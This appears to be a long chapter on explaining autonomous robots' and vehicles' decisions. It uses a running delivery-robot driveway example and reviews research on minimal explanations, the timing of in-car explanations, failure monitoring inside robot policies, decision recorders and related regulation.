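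A minimal explanation can also hide an error that the full list would reveal. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people without training in AI watched a program play a strategy game. One group saw the program's expected rewards as bars, one for each type of reward. Another saw maps of the parts of the scene that most affected its values, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. People who saw both described the program's reasoning significantly better than those who saw neither. But how well people predicted its next move varied from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time.

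The program had a flaw that Anderson and colleagues call paranoia. It predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly units even for actions that attacked enemies, although it attacked friends only when it had no alternative. Eight of the 124 participants noticed the flaw, and all eight had seen the bars. A minimal sufficient explanation uses the differences between actions, so a false penalty of the same size on both cancels out and cannot appear in it.

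### The fewest corrections to what someone believes

A count of reasons doesn't reflect what the listener already knows. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start instead from the difference between the robot's model of its task and the person's. Their example is Fetch, a robot that may topple over if it drives without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. To deliver a block, it picks the block up, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. Someone who thinks the robot can drive without tucking will think that step is wasted.

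This person's beliefs differ from the robot's model on three points. Driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. But one correction, that driving requires a tucked arm, is enough to make the plan look right. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a minimally complete explanation, the smallest set of corrections after which the robot's plan is also the best plan according to the person's model. In symbols, if M is the corrected model and C(π, M) the cost of plan π in it, then

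C(π, M) = the lowest cost of any plan in M.

Here, "complete" means only that no better plan remains in the corrected model, and the person may still be wrong about everything else.

A later discovery can undo such an explanation. If the person learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because they expect a separate step to lower it and don't know that tucking the arm does so. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define the minimally monotonic explanation, a longer version that no further correction can overturn. For Fetch, it contains two corrections, that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. The longer version suits people who will work with a robot for months, since they are likely to learn more about it.

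Chakraborti and colleagues found that how much minimally complete explanations could leave out varied across three standard planning domains. In two of them, they introduced ten errors into the human model, and the explanations corrected between one and three. In the third, they introduced five errors, and the explanations had to correct four or all five. The search for an explanation also slows as the number of errors grows. On one problem, it took 18 seconds with three errors and almost two hours with ten.

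At the driveway, an operator who knows the estimate but believes the limit is 30% needs to be told only the correct limit. For the neighbour who knows about the flat battery, the method would produce a single correction, that the car's reversing light is on. This would replace the neighbour's true belief with the robot's mistake. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this in principle, since the person can dispute an explanation and have the robot's model updated instead. Their algorithms assume that the robot knows what the person believes, and that people can work out the best plan as well as the planner can.

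The follow-up, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation - An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), tested the approach on people in a mock search-and-rescue task. Participants played the robot and explained routes through a damaged building to a teammate with an outdated map. Twelve of them had only to show that the route was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another ten were also asked to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. This suggests that people can find a minimal explanation but don't necessarily choose it when they have plenty of time and the full list of differences is not very long.

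Some participants shortened the explanation further. If the teammate had already seen the robot drive through a corridor marked as blocked, these participants didn't need to mention that the rubble had gone. If they could guess which alternative route the teammate had in mind (the foil), they had to rule out only that one.

A robot can also reduce the need for explanation by doing what people expect, but its plans may then be less efficient. In the same study, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 units and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while plans that already looked right to the person had a cost of 16 and needed none. Participants still asked for an explanation of plans in this last group about a third of the time.

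### Which decisions need an explanation

A delivery robot makes thousands of decisions on one trip, and even one line for each would be too much to read. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, suggest comparing each decision with a simple default, such as repeating the previous action. Their method runs the policy many times, substitutes the default in randomly selected situations, and checks whether each run succeeds, for example by reaching a certain score. A situation ranks high if runs tend to succeed when the policy chooses the action there and fail when the default replaces it. The scoring formulas come from software testing, where engineers use them to find faulty lines of code.

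To check the ranking, Pouget and colleagues kept only the policy's highest-ranked decisions and used the default for all others. In the video game Breakout, keeping the policy's decisions in 10% of the situations recovered 90% of the original score, and in Pong it took 21%. Because some situations recur often, the policy still made the choice in 54% of the steps in Breakout and 42% in Pong. In Space Invaders, 30% of the situations accounted for 93% of the steps, so the ranking would have saved a reader very little work. In six of the 23 Atari games, the reduced policies never recovered 90% of the score. Pouget and colleagues did not test whether the rankings help people.

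Another approach shows people a policy's key moments as video clips. The best-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, measures the importance of a situation by the gap between the values of the best and worst actions. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each clip includes what happened just before and after, for context.

This measure can miss the decisions that people want explained. At the driveway, the best option (waiting) and the worst (the detour) are only 15 units apart. On an empty pavement, going straight on has no penalty and turning back still has a penalty of 35. This gap of 35 makes the empty pavement count as more important, although nobody would ask why the robot kept going. The comparison with a default works better, because on an empty pavement the robot repeats its previous action anyway, so the substitution changes nothing.

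*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that clips chosen for importance show an agent's best performance, so they are less useful for learning about its limitations. They can also make good and bad agents look alike. *I Don't Think So* (2021), a paper on comparing agents, points out that different agents often share the same important moments, such as escaping danger, and may act alike in them even if one is far better overall. Pouget and colleagues found something similar in a task of balancing a pole on a cart, where a good and a poor policy chose the same action in 80% of the top-ranked tenth of situations. Most of the difference between the two policies was in lower-ranked situations.

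*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) replaces the clips with text. The program records 50 runs of an agent, converts each observation and action into words, and has a language model summarize the patterns. It was tested on seven agents, one of which acted at random, in small grid worlds. The summaries largely agreed with those of six experts. In a user study, people preferred the summaries to HIGHLIGHTS clips and identified the agents at least as well with the summaries as with the clips. One summary noted that an agent avoided moving obstacles but took unnecessary turns when the obstacles were close together, a weakness that a clip of its best moment would probably not show.

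Admoni and colleagues also had to decide how specific a summary should be. They generated ten summaries for each agent and measured how close each was in meaning to the average of all ten. The closest tended to be general enough to fit many situations, while the furthest contained details of particular ones. They chose the fifth closest as a compromise. Because the language model is given only behaviour and rewards, its summaries describe what an agent tends to do but cannot establish why. Behaviour in a grid world with a few possible moves is also much easier to summarize than the trace of a language-model agent that has spent hours calling tools and editing files.

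### What a short explanation hides

Each of the short explanations for the driveway leaves out the reflection, which is what a developer most needs to find. "Collision risk" is sufficient by the definition of Juozapaitis and colleagues, but it doesn't show where the 26% came from. People may not notice the gap, because they like short explanations. Weld and Bansal cite the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's finding that people preferred a one-clause explanation to a two-clause one even when the longer one was more probable. They also cite a finding that merely giving an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true.

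Weld and Bansal's answer is to let people ask for more until they are satisfied. At the driveway, the layers might be:

1. Stopped because of collision risk.
2. Expected harm of crossing 26 units, cost of waiting 20, of which 15 for lateness.
3. Estimated chance that the car moves 26%, of which 20 percentage points from an apparent reversing light.
4. The camera frames and the detector's score for the lamp.

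The neighbour can stop at the first layer and the operator at the third, while a developer who opens the fourth may recognize the reflection. Weld and Bansal also want people to be able to ask what led the system to a conclusion and to see the training examples that most influenced it. In the driveway case, these examples might show that the detector was trained on very few pictures of shiny bumpers.

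Kulesza and colleagues also suggest layering explanations, because their participants mostly read the sheets about particular songs and seldom looked at the diagram of the whole process. But half of those who did look at the diagram later described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. A designer could therefore explain the particular decision first and offer the general account as the next step.

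Layers help only if the system has stored them and somebody opens them. Nobody has a reason to question a stop that looks sensible, so the robot could stop for the same reflection every afternoon for a month while people accept "collision risk" each time. A system could follow Mallah's suggestion and report more when it is uncertain, for example when a decision is close. This would have flagged an estimate only six points above the limit. But a detector can be badly wrong with high confidence, and an estimate of 90% would not have looked close. To catch such mistakes, a developer has to open some of the full records at random, including those whose short explanations look right.

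## Explaining while the system is acting

A real-time explanation reaches someone just before or during the action, while that person can still respond to it. By the time a developer reads the delivery robot's records, the robot has already waited at the driveway and the parcel is late. An operator who reads "about to cross: no movement detected" and sees the car start to roll can stop the robot. If the message is "stopped: apparent reversing light" but the light is a reflection, the operator can mark it as one, which lowers the robot's estimate and lets it cross. People who can't stop or correct a system can at least prepare, as when a passenger hears that their car is about to brake and puts down a cup of coffee.

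An explanation given afterwards can't help with any of this, but it doesn't interrupt the task. A real-time explanation takes attention away from something else, such as another robot with a more urgent problem.

### A test for interrupting

Write q for the chance that the listener can change the outcome, B for the benefit if they do, and A for the cost of their attention. The system should explain now if

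q × B > A.

Suppose the robot is at the driveway and a remote operator has a 0.5 chance of answering in time. Waiting means a loss of 20 units, and crossing has an expected harm of 6 once somebody has recognized the reflection, so a timely answer saves 14. If reading the message and looking at the picture takes 3 units of attention, asking is worth 0.5 × 14 − 3 = 4 units, and the robot should ask. The neighbour cannot release the robot, so q is zero and sending the neighbour the same message fails the test.

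This calculation relies on hindsight, since the robot has not identified the glow as a reflection. If the light were real, the operator would confirm the stop and the question would save nothing. If a share r of such glows are reflections, asking is worth 7r − 3 units on average, which is positive only when r is above 3/7, or about 43%. A robot therefore needs some record of how often its detector is wrong to determine whether asking is worthwhile.

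Operators also make mistakes, as the remote worker in Michigan did about the school bus. If an operator releases the robot in front of a car and the car hits it, the penalty is 100 units, compared with 20 for waiting. The extra 80 units would cancel the gain from twenty questions worth 4 units each.

The test leaves out reassurance and anticipation. A passenger with no controls has a q of zero, so by this test a driverless car should never explain anything to its passengers. Experiments suggest this is too strict, because people value some explanations they cannot act on.

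### How long people need

The chance of a timely answer depends on how fast people can take in a message and act on it. Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues (2025) measured this with one-word messages in *Timing Matters*. Seventeen people played a computer game in which the name of a colour appeared for two seconds, and they had to move between three lanes to collect coins of that colour. They took 2.58 seconds on average to respond, close to the 3 seconds an earlier model of attention had predicted.

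Bairy and colleagues conclude that people need at least three seconds to process a simple explanation. This figure is rough because the coins appeared at random, so people may have spent some of the time waiting for the right one. In a simpler task, the average time ranged from 1.2 seconds for pressing the up arrow to 3.16 seconds for the down arrow, which suggests that responding can take as long as reading. The explanations were also just colour names, which told people what to do but not why. Someone who has to judge whether a light is a reflection will probably need longer.

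A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres in three seconds. If a child runs into the road 20 metres ahead, no explanation can help anyone intervene, and the car should brake without explaining first. Yet according to Bairy and colleagues, Shen and colleagues (2020) found that users mainly seek explanations at critical moments such as near-collisions. The car can explain the stop a few seconds later, which may calm the passenger but is too late for anyone to change it.

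### Before or after the action

Many actions leave more time, so a system can choose when to explain them. *Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) compared four approaches in a driving simulator. Each of 32 people took four drives of six to eight minutes in a fully automated car, which did three unexpected but reasonable things per drive, such as changing lanes or taking another route. On one drive the car gave no explanations. On another it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third it explained each action within a second afterwards, and on the fourth it explained what it was about to do and asked for permission.

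People rated their trust in the car highest when it explained beforehand. They also preferred the car that did this to the silent car and to the one that asked permission. Du and colleagues conclude that people preferred it to the car that explained afterwards too, but give no separate figures for that comparison. Anxiety and mental workload did not change significantly. Both were low to begin with, averaging 2.6 on a seven-point scale and 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 20, so explanations had little room to reduce them.

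The researchers had told the drivers not to take over, so explaining in advance could not change the outcome. The gain in trust must have come from something else, probably from being able to anticipate what the car would do, which the test for interrupting does not count. Asking permission did give drivers a say, but they gave it lower trust ratings than explaining and going ahead, and thought the car that asked was less intelligent. When they ranked the four drives by trust, however, they put asking permission roughly level with explaining beforehand, and both well above the other two.

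The study's four drives contained different events, which weakens the comparison between them. The car that explained beforehand met an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car, while the one that explained afterwards met a truck that had stopped abruptly. Some of the difference in trust may therefore be due to these events. Seven seconds' notice would also be difficult for a real car, which at 50 km/h would have to plan its actions almost 100 metres ahead. A World Economic Forum article about the study (2019) makes the same point, noting that advance explanations will depend on better information about the road.

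Du and colleagues think timing explains why earlier studies disagreed. In three of them, cars that explained in advance gained trust or approval. In the fourth, by Körber and colleagues (2018), the car asked the driver to take over and explained why only afterwards. Trust did not rise significantly, although people felt they understood the system better. *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a systematic review of 59 articles, also recommends explaining before the action.

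The best time to explain may differ between countries. *Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Effects of Explanations on Drivers' Trust* (Robert, Du and Yang, 2022) tested the same four conditions in an online survey of 118 people from different cultures, who watched videos of an automated car. Culture affected trust and preference only when the car explained itself. People from higher-context cultures, in which speakers leave more for the listener to infer, then trusted and liked the car more, and the effect was strongest when it asked for permission. Asking for permission made the car look less intelligent in a Michigan simulator, but people elsewhere might welcome it.

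Outside driving, Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024) found in *When to Explain?* that the best timing depends on whether the system is biased. They showed 303 people either a biased or an unbiased AI system. Explanations beforehand seemed most valuable when the system was biased, and explanations afterwards when it was not. In either case, people who received both felt better able to match their trust to the system's quality, though some of the content was redundant. Designers usually don't know about a bias in advance, so they can't choose the timing to suit it, and giving both explanations is safer when the listener has time. But the study measured how well calibrated people felt their trust was, which is weaker evidence than whether they relied on the system only when it was right.

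### Messages that help and messages that people like

Ratings of trust and preference can also be a poor guide to a message's effects. In a study that Du and colleagues summarize, Koo and colleagues (2015) tested messages that a car gave before it acted. They compared messages about how the car was acting, such as "braking", with messages about why, such as "obstacle ahead". People felt most positive when they received only the "why" messages. They drove most safely with both kinds, although this was less pleasant, and least safely with only the "how" messages.

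People therefore drove most safely with a different message from the one they liked best. A manufacturer that chose messages by customer satisfaction would drop the "how" part, which would be a mistake for someone who still has to steer but might do no harm for a passenger in a driverless car. The finding about "how" messages also applies to operators, because a message like "robot stopping" takes their attention without giving them anything to check.

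### Speaking up, waiting and keeping quiet

A system that explains only when asked avoids interrupting people, but they have to notice that something is wrong before they can ask, and a robot may detect its failure first. *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025) cites a study by LeMasurier and colleagues in which people preferred a robot that explained its failures unprompted to one that waited for a question. They also thought it more trustworthy and intelligent. Unprompted explanations are especially easy to justify after a failure, because the robot usually needs help anyway.

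For ordinary actions, surprise is a better guide to when an explanation is needed. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a study in which people considered scenes of a robot helping to clean a kitchen. The more an action surprised them, the more they wanted an explanation, and they preferred a concise one that gave the robot's intention and the relevant circumstances. The researchers then wrote an algorithm that identifies surprising actions, so that the robot can explain only those.

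Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) tested selective explanations on passengers in *When2Talk*. Forty-one people aged 19 to 30 wore virtual-reality headsets and rode in a simulated driverless car, sometimes watching the road and sometimes using a phone. Under one policy, the car announced every event immediately. Under the other, it immediately announced only an emergency vehicle, waited 20 seconds before mentioning a blocked drop-off point or a later arrival time, and said nothing about a pedestrian crossing, roadworks or a slight slowdown. The researchers had fixed these choices in advance.

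| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Announces everything | Speaks selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Felt like an interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Communication was appropriate | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |

The fall in interruption is convincing. The emergency-vehicle message had the same wording and timing under both policies, but people gave it slightly different interruption scores, so a gap of half a point means little. For the other five events, the score fell by between 1.5 and 2.3 points. The loss of usefulness came from the events that the car did not mention. Messages that arrived 20 seconds late were not significantly less useful than immediate ones.

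These passengers could not change the car's behaviour either, yet they rated the emergency-vehicle message at 5.9 out of 7 for usefulness. One participant liked that it "confirms that the car noticed the event too". This also helps to explain why people found an announcement useful even when they could see a pedestrian crossing, since without it they could not be sure that the car had detected the pedestrian. The more people trusted automated vehicles before the experiment, the more appropriate they found the selective policy compared with the other one (a correlation of 0.79), which suggests that silence suits passengers who already believe the car is paying attention.

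The test for interrupting can allow for this with an extra term, R, for the value of reassurance and preparation:

q × B + R > A.

R might be large for a nervous passenger on a first trip and close to zero for an operator supervising twenty robots. Because the delayed messages succeeded, a system should also compare speaking now with speaking later. Suppose the operator is busy with another robot when the question from the driveway arrives, so their attention is worth 9 units instead of 3. Asking would then cause a net loss of 2 units. If the operator is free again half a minute later, asking is worthwhile if a timely answer would still save more than 6 units.

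### Reading reasons off a vote

An explanation given while a system is acting has to be ready in time to be useful. This is easiest when reasons are already part of how the system decides. *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) explains the moves of a robot navigator that decides by vote. The voters are small procedures called Advisors, each representing one consideration, such as getting close to the target. Some Advisors are strict rules that can order or veto a move. If they don't decide the move, the others each score every remaining move from 0 to 10, and the robot takes the one with the highest total.

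In the worked example, four Advisors score four moves, and the fourth is a long step forward.

| Advisor's aim | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Relative support for move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.49 |
| Stay away from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Use well-travelled areas | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −0.34 |
| Go somewhere unfamiliar | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 |
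| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 | |

To measure how strongly each Advisor supports the chosen move relative to the others, the program subtracts the Advisor's average score from its score for that move and divides by the standard deviation of its scores. The first two Advisors both gave move 4 the full 10 points, but the second scored moves 2 and 3 almost as high, so its relative support is lower. The program leaves out every Advisor whose support is between −0.75 and 0.75, translates the support of the rest into phrases, and puts the phrases into a template. The robot then explains that it decided to move forward a lot because it wants to get close to the target, although it doesn't want to go somewhere it has already been.

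The program uses the same numbers to answer two other questions, "Why not do something else?" and "How sure are you?" To answer the first, it picks out the Advisors that clearly preferred one of the two moves. To answer the second, it combines the Advisors' level of agreement with a measure of how far the winning total stands out from the others. In this example, the robot would say that it is not sure, because its reasons conflict.

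Korpan and colleagues ran the program while the robot travelled to 230 destinations in a simulation of a real office floor. The program explained 107,902 decisions, taking an average of 2.52 milliseconds for each, or 3.08 for those that went to a vote. This is about a thousandth of the time people needed to act on a single word in Bairy and colleagues' game. For a system of this kind, computing an explanation takes negligible time, and the only real constraint is the listener's attention.

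An explanation produced quickly from the real votes can still select its reasons poorly. In the example, the explanation omits the Advisor that favored staying away from obstacles. Without that Advisor's scores, moves 3 and 4 would have tied at 12 points each, and the robot would have chosen between them at random. An operator who wanted to know why the robot chose one over the other would have needed that reason too. Korpan and colleagues set the cut-offs by inspecting thousands of decisions and had not yet tested the explanations on people. With their settings, the robot was "really sure" of only 2.4% of the decisions that went to a vote, so a companion who kept asking would rarely get a confident answer.

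### Speaking when the car departs from a request

Policies learned by neural networks have no such list of reasons, so some designers have a language model write the explanation. Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, do this for a simulated taxi. The passenger can ask it to drive faster, drive more carefully or stop. Policies trained by reinforcement learning control the speed, and three modules based on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and by now old language model, deal with the passenger:

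1. The first turns the passenger's words into one of the three requests and asks for confirmation.
2. The second compares the request with what the car is doing and with a short description of the surroundings up to 50 metres away, and decides whether to explain.
3. The third, if called on, writes one or two friendly sentences about the most important safety reason nearby.

The car therefore speaks when it departs from the passenger's request, for example when it slows down for a traffic light after a request to go faster. This is a practical way to detect surprise, because the request records what the passenger expects. It also takes little of the passenger's attention, since the car can stay silent when it follows the request.

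The first module interpreted 32 out of 33 test requests correctly, but it treated the other, a request to stop, as a request to drive more carefully. Braoui and colleagues judged the other two modules from examples. They found the explanations useful when a request was delayed or overridden for safety, but of little value for small changes of speed. They did not test the system with passengers or report how long the explanations took, which matters for any system that has to call a language model twice before giving an explanation.

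A more serious weakness is that the second module's instructions call for an explanation only if the car departs from the request for a clear safety reason. If the car slowed down because of a fault, the passenger might get no explanation, even though that is when asking it to stop would be most useful.

The third module receives the request, the action and the scene, but not the driving policy's internal values, and generates a reason that would fit. In one published example, the explanation is that the taxi is accelerating to merge smoothly with the traffic ahead. The simulated road had a single lane in each direction and the taxi could not change lanes, so it can only have been catching up with the vehicle in front. A timely explanation of this kind may reassure a passenger even if it does not give the actual reason for the decision.

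### MIND: watching a policy from the inside

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a method that looks for reasons inside the network instead. It works on vision-language-action policies, neural networks that take a camera image and a written instruction and produce a robot's next movement. In the paper's running example, a robot arm has to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate, but the gripper closes before it reaches the bowl. An observer cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early.

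The first step is to break the network's activity into parts that people can interpret. At each moment, a layer in the middle of the network holds long lists of numbers. No single number has a clear meaning, because the network spreads each idea over many of them. MIND trains a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list x as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features:

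x ≈ b + Σ αᵢuᵢ.

Here uᵢ is the pattern for feature i, αᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training penalizes both inaccurate reconstruction and a large sum of the αᵢ, so most features are off most of the time. In OpenVLA, one of the three policies in the study, only about 40 to 50 of 16,384 features were active at once.

MIND then names the features from a fixed list of concepts, which are either states, such as "bowl grasped", or decisions, such as "gripper closing next". A feature gets a name only if the concept is true at least 90% of the times the feature is active, and the name counts as reliable only if this also holds on recordings not used to choose it. For decisions, Ahmed and colleagues also test whether the feature influences the policy's actions, by forcing it to a high value while the robot runs. In OpenVLA this worked for 12 of 14 movements. Forcing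 the feature for a movement raised the share of steps in that direction from at most 25% to at least 92%.

In a second policy, π0.5, forcing a feature named for one direction moved the arm along the correct axis but in the opposite direction. The share of steps in the named direction fell from 36% to 6%. The feature was linked to the movement, but someone who relied on its name to correct the arm would have made things worse.

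While the robot works, MIND records whether each named feature is on, how much it has been on over three periods of different lengths, and how often it switches on and off. It multiplies these numbers, z, by weights, w, learned from successful and failed attempts, and adds the results to get a failure score, s. If the score stays above a limit for three frames in a row, MIND raises an alarm.

Because the score is a sum, its distance from the average score of a successful attempt splits exactly into one part for each number:

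s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ),

where the bars mark averages over successful attempts. MIND adds up the parts that belong to each concept and reports the largest. If "gripper closing next" is on while "gripper near bowl" is off, the report is that the policy decided to close too early. A small language model then writes a short note, using only the instruction and the monitor's record.

In one recorded failure of this kind, the alarm came 32 steps after the attempt began to go wrong. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30% of the evidence, and no feature for "bowl grasped" ever activated. The largest share, 32%, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame, which suggests that something is unusual without showing what. The named concepts are only the ones that best predict failure, and they may accompany the fault rather than cause it.

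MIND works well as an alarm in simulation. Ahmed and colleagues compared it with a monitor that used the network's full activity and so could not name what it detected. On π0.5, MIND caught 99% of failures, while the other monitor caught 95%. MIND raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, compared with 6% for the other monitor. It typically raised the alarm 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25.

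Results on a physical robot were much weaker. The robot had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, or stack cups. The main version of the monitor could not reliably distinguish failures from successes. The best of several variants caught 8 of 11 failures on the stove task, with one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. The alarm typically came two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. This could be valuable if the alarm stopped the arm automatically, but it is less useful if a person has to be told first, since people took longer than two seconds to act even on the name of a colour.

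MIND's notes are much less reliable than its alarms. They named the right type of failure for 15 of 48 failures with OpenVLA, about a third of those with π0.5 in simulation, and 3 of the 8 stove failures the researchers could check. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well, so the language model probably isn't causing the errors. Ahmed and colleagues attribute them to the list of concepts, which omits the task stages that distinguish one failure from another.

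A wrong note may do little harm during the task, because the operator will stop the arm whichever failure has occurred. It could do more harm afterwards, when a developer uses it to fix the robot's behavior. On the stove task, the notes mainly confused failing to grasp the lid with failing to put it down in the right place, so a developer who believed a wrong note would start work on the wrong movement.

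## Explaining after the event

After an action is over, people or programs can explain it using records, replay or questioning. An after-the-fact explanation can only affect later decisions. Once a delivery robot has left a driveway, for example, nobody can change whether it stopped there. But whoever is looking for the cause has hours or weeks instead of seconds.

### What time adds and what it takes away

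A developer can use that time to gather evidence the robot never had. The car's owner can confirm that the engine was off, and comparing forty stops at other driveways may show that the sun was low each time. The developer can also use replay, running a recorded situation again, often with one thing changed, to see whether the decision changes. For example, the developer could paint the glow out of the camera frame and check whether the robot now crosses. By then everyone also knows that the car never moved.

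*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented accident to illustrate the value of evidence from outside the robot. Rose, an elderly woman with a care robot, falls in her kitchen, and the robot does not raise the alarm. Its recorder shows that the connection to the home's central hub kept failing, that the sensors were producing faulty data, and that the robot had asked aloud for help with the connection. Rose probably did not understand the request. The likely cause of the sensor fault was the disinfectant that the cleaner regularly used to wipe the robot. Investigators learned of this by interviewing the cleaner, and no recorder inside the robot could have shown it.

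The investigators then draw a graph of causes and check each link with the but-for test. The graph includes things that should have happened but did not. Rose had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, for example, but the bracelet would not have helped, because its signal went through the same failing hub. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall, and their first recommendation is a backup connection.

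Delay also destroys evidence, because the sun moves, the owner drives away, and the robot may overwrite its camera frames. Knowing the outcome can mislead people too. Someone who knows that the car stayed put may think the stop was obviously wrong, but if the robot's estimates are accurate, a car with an estimated 26% chance of moving will stay put about three times out of four.

Studies of human drivers provide some evidence on how delay changes explanations. In *NARRATE*, Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected explanations of 2,050 driving events from 35 experienced drivers and driving instructors on a 14.5 km route through Brisbane. The drivers explained some of their actions in the car and others afterwards, while watching 15-second replays. The median explanation was 13 words long in the car and 19 in the replay interviews. The later explanations more often used words that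 reconstruct the scene, while those from the car were more about position and control. Drivers mentioned what might happen next in 69% of explanations in the car and 70% of those afterwards. The similarity is surprising, because the interviewers also asked what could have happened otherwise.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two sets mostly cover different events. The replay interviews dealt with events that had been unsafe or impractical to discuss on the road, or that the driver had explained too briefly. Only 333 events have both kinds of explanation, and in most of those an engineer in the car had marked the first explanation as insufficient, so a longer second one is to be expected. The replays also continued for about five seconds after the manoeuvre, so a driver who recalled worrying that another car might pull out had just seen whether it did.

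### What a decision record must hold

People can at least try to remember their reasons, but a robot has only what it stored. A record of its actions might read "16:02:10 stopped, 16:02:55 moved off". A dog, a high kerb or an order from the operator could have produced the same two entries, so nobody could work back from them to the reflection. A decision record stores the inputs, estimates, options and rules in force at the moment of the decision. For the driveway, it would need:

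- the camera frame and the detector's score for the apparent reversing light;
- the estimate of 0.26, and how much each piece of evidence added to it;
- the limit of 0.2, and the costs of 100 and 20 that produce it;
- the options considered and their values, which were 26 for crossing, 20 for waiting and 35 for the detour;
- the software version, and the component that made the choice;
- any message to an operator, and the reply.

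The record needs the software version, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the developers have raised the penalty for waiting to 30 units since the stop. If they replay the recorded frame on the current software, the robot will cross, and they may conclude that the stop was a one-off glitch. If a system makes random choices, the record also needs the random numbers, or a replay may differ from the original by chance.

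The messages matter because the person who could have intervened may share the blame. In *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger point out that a court may want to know what explanations users received before and during the event. Without that information, the court can't judge whether a user who failed to intervene had enough warning. They add that courts may need failure rates for the whole fleet, which a single robot's record can't provide.

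One part of a system often acts on another part's mistake. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff imagines an investigator asking a self-driving car why it did not stop for a pedestrian. The car replies that another car was close behind and that it could not perform an alternative manoeuvre. Follow-up questions about the manoeuvre eventually reveal that the image-processing module had not recognized the pedestrian as human, because packages hid part of the person's body. These questions work only if the record links each decision to the component that supplied the information for it.

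"Why not?" questions are harder, since the log may not include options that the system never considered. Winikoff describes two ways to prepare for them. The system can store the alternatives at the time, which takes more space but keeps the explanation separate from the system, or the explaining program can later test variants of the situation on the component, which requires a working copy of the component as it was. Either way, the record has to be safe from tampering, and Winikoff suggests separate hardware or encryption. Tampering is a concern when people might sue the company that keeps the record.

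### The ethical black box

Aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots and other autonomous systems should carry an equivalent that continuously records sensor data and relevant internal states. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) extends the idea to robots with a separate module for ethical reasoning. If the box stored that module's successive states before an accident, an investigator could find out exactly why the module made the wrong choice. The paper does not settle which data the box should record, how often it should record them, or how to protect the privacy of people the robot films, such as passers-by on a pavement.

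Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that the project behind the ethical black box built and tested versions for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) then published a first draft of a standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. In the draft, data flow only from the robot to the box, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. One proposed use is for a robot to answer "why did you just do that?" from its own box, but Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that reading from the box would break the one-way rule.

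The draft includes an optional field for the robot's decision, in which the reason is also optional. In the example record, a wheeled robot turns left, and the reason is "obstacle detected". Of the fields specific to operational data, the draft requires only the robot's clock time and a checksum, a number for detecting corrupted data. A manufacturer could therefore follow the draft and still produce a box that records neither the robot's decisions nor the reasons for them.

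Timing is another weakness. The draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, and camera images perhaps every ten. If the reflection at the driveway lasted three seconds, a camera frame every ten seconds would have only a 30% chance of catching it. Saving a frame whenever the robot makes a decision that people may question, such as a stop, would be better. Storage is also limited, so new records overwrite the oldest when the box is full. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues give 17 to 25 hours as the typical capacity of a flight recorder and as little as 30 seconds for a car's. Thirty seconds may be enough for a crash, but a developer who hears about the driveway a week later needs a copy stored somewhere else.

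### What the law requires

The law requires some recording of events, but seldom of the reasons for a system's decisions. Under the EU's General Safety Regulation, new cars must have an event data recorder, which stores details such as speed and braking just before, during and after a collision. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that can keep their lane without constant supervision, requires a second device that records when the automated system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. These records can show whether a person or the system was driving, but not why the system steered as it did.

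The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, comes closer to requiring a decision record. Machines with some autonomy and "self-evolving" behaviour, which might include a delivery robot that learns, must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. However, the data is meant for authorities checking that the machine meets the rules, so an injured pedestrian could not simply ask for it.

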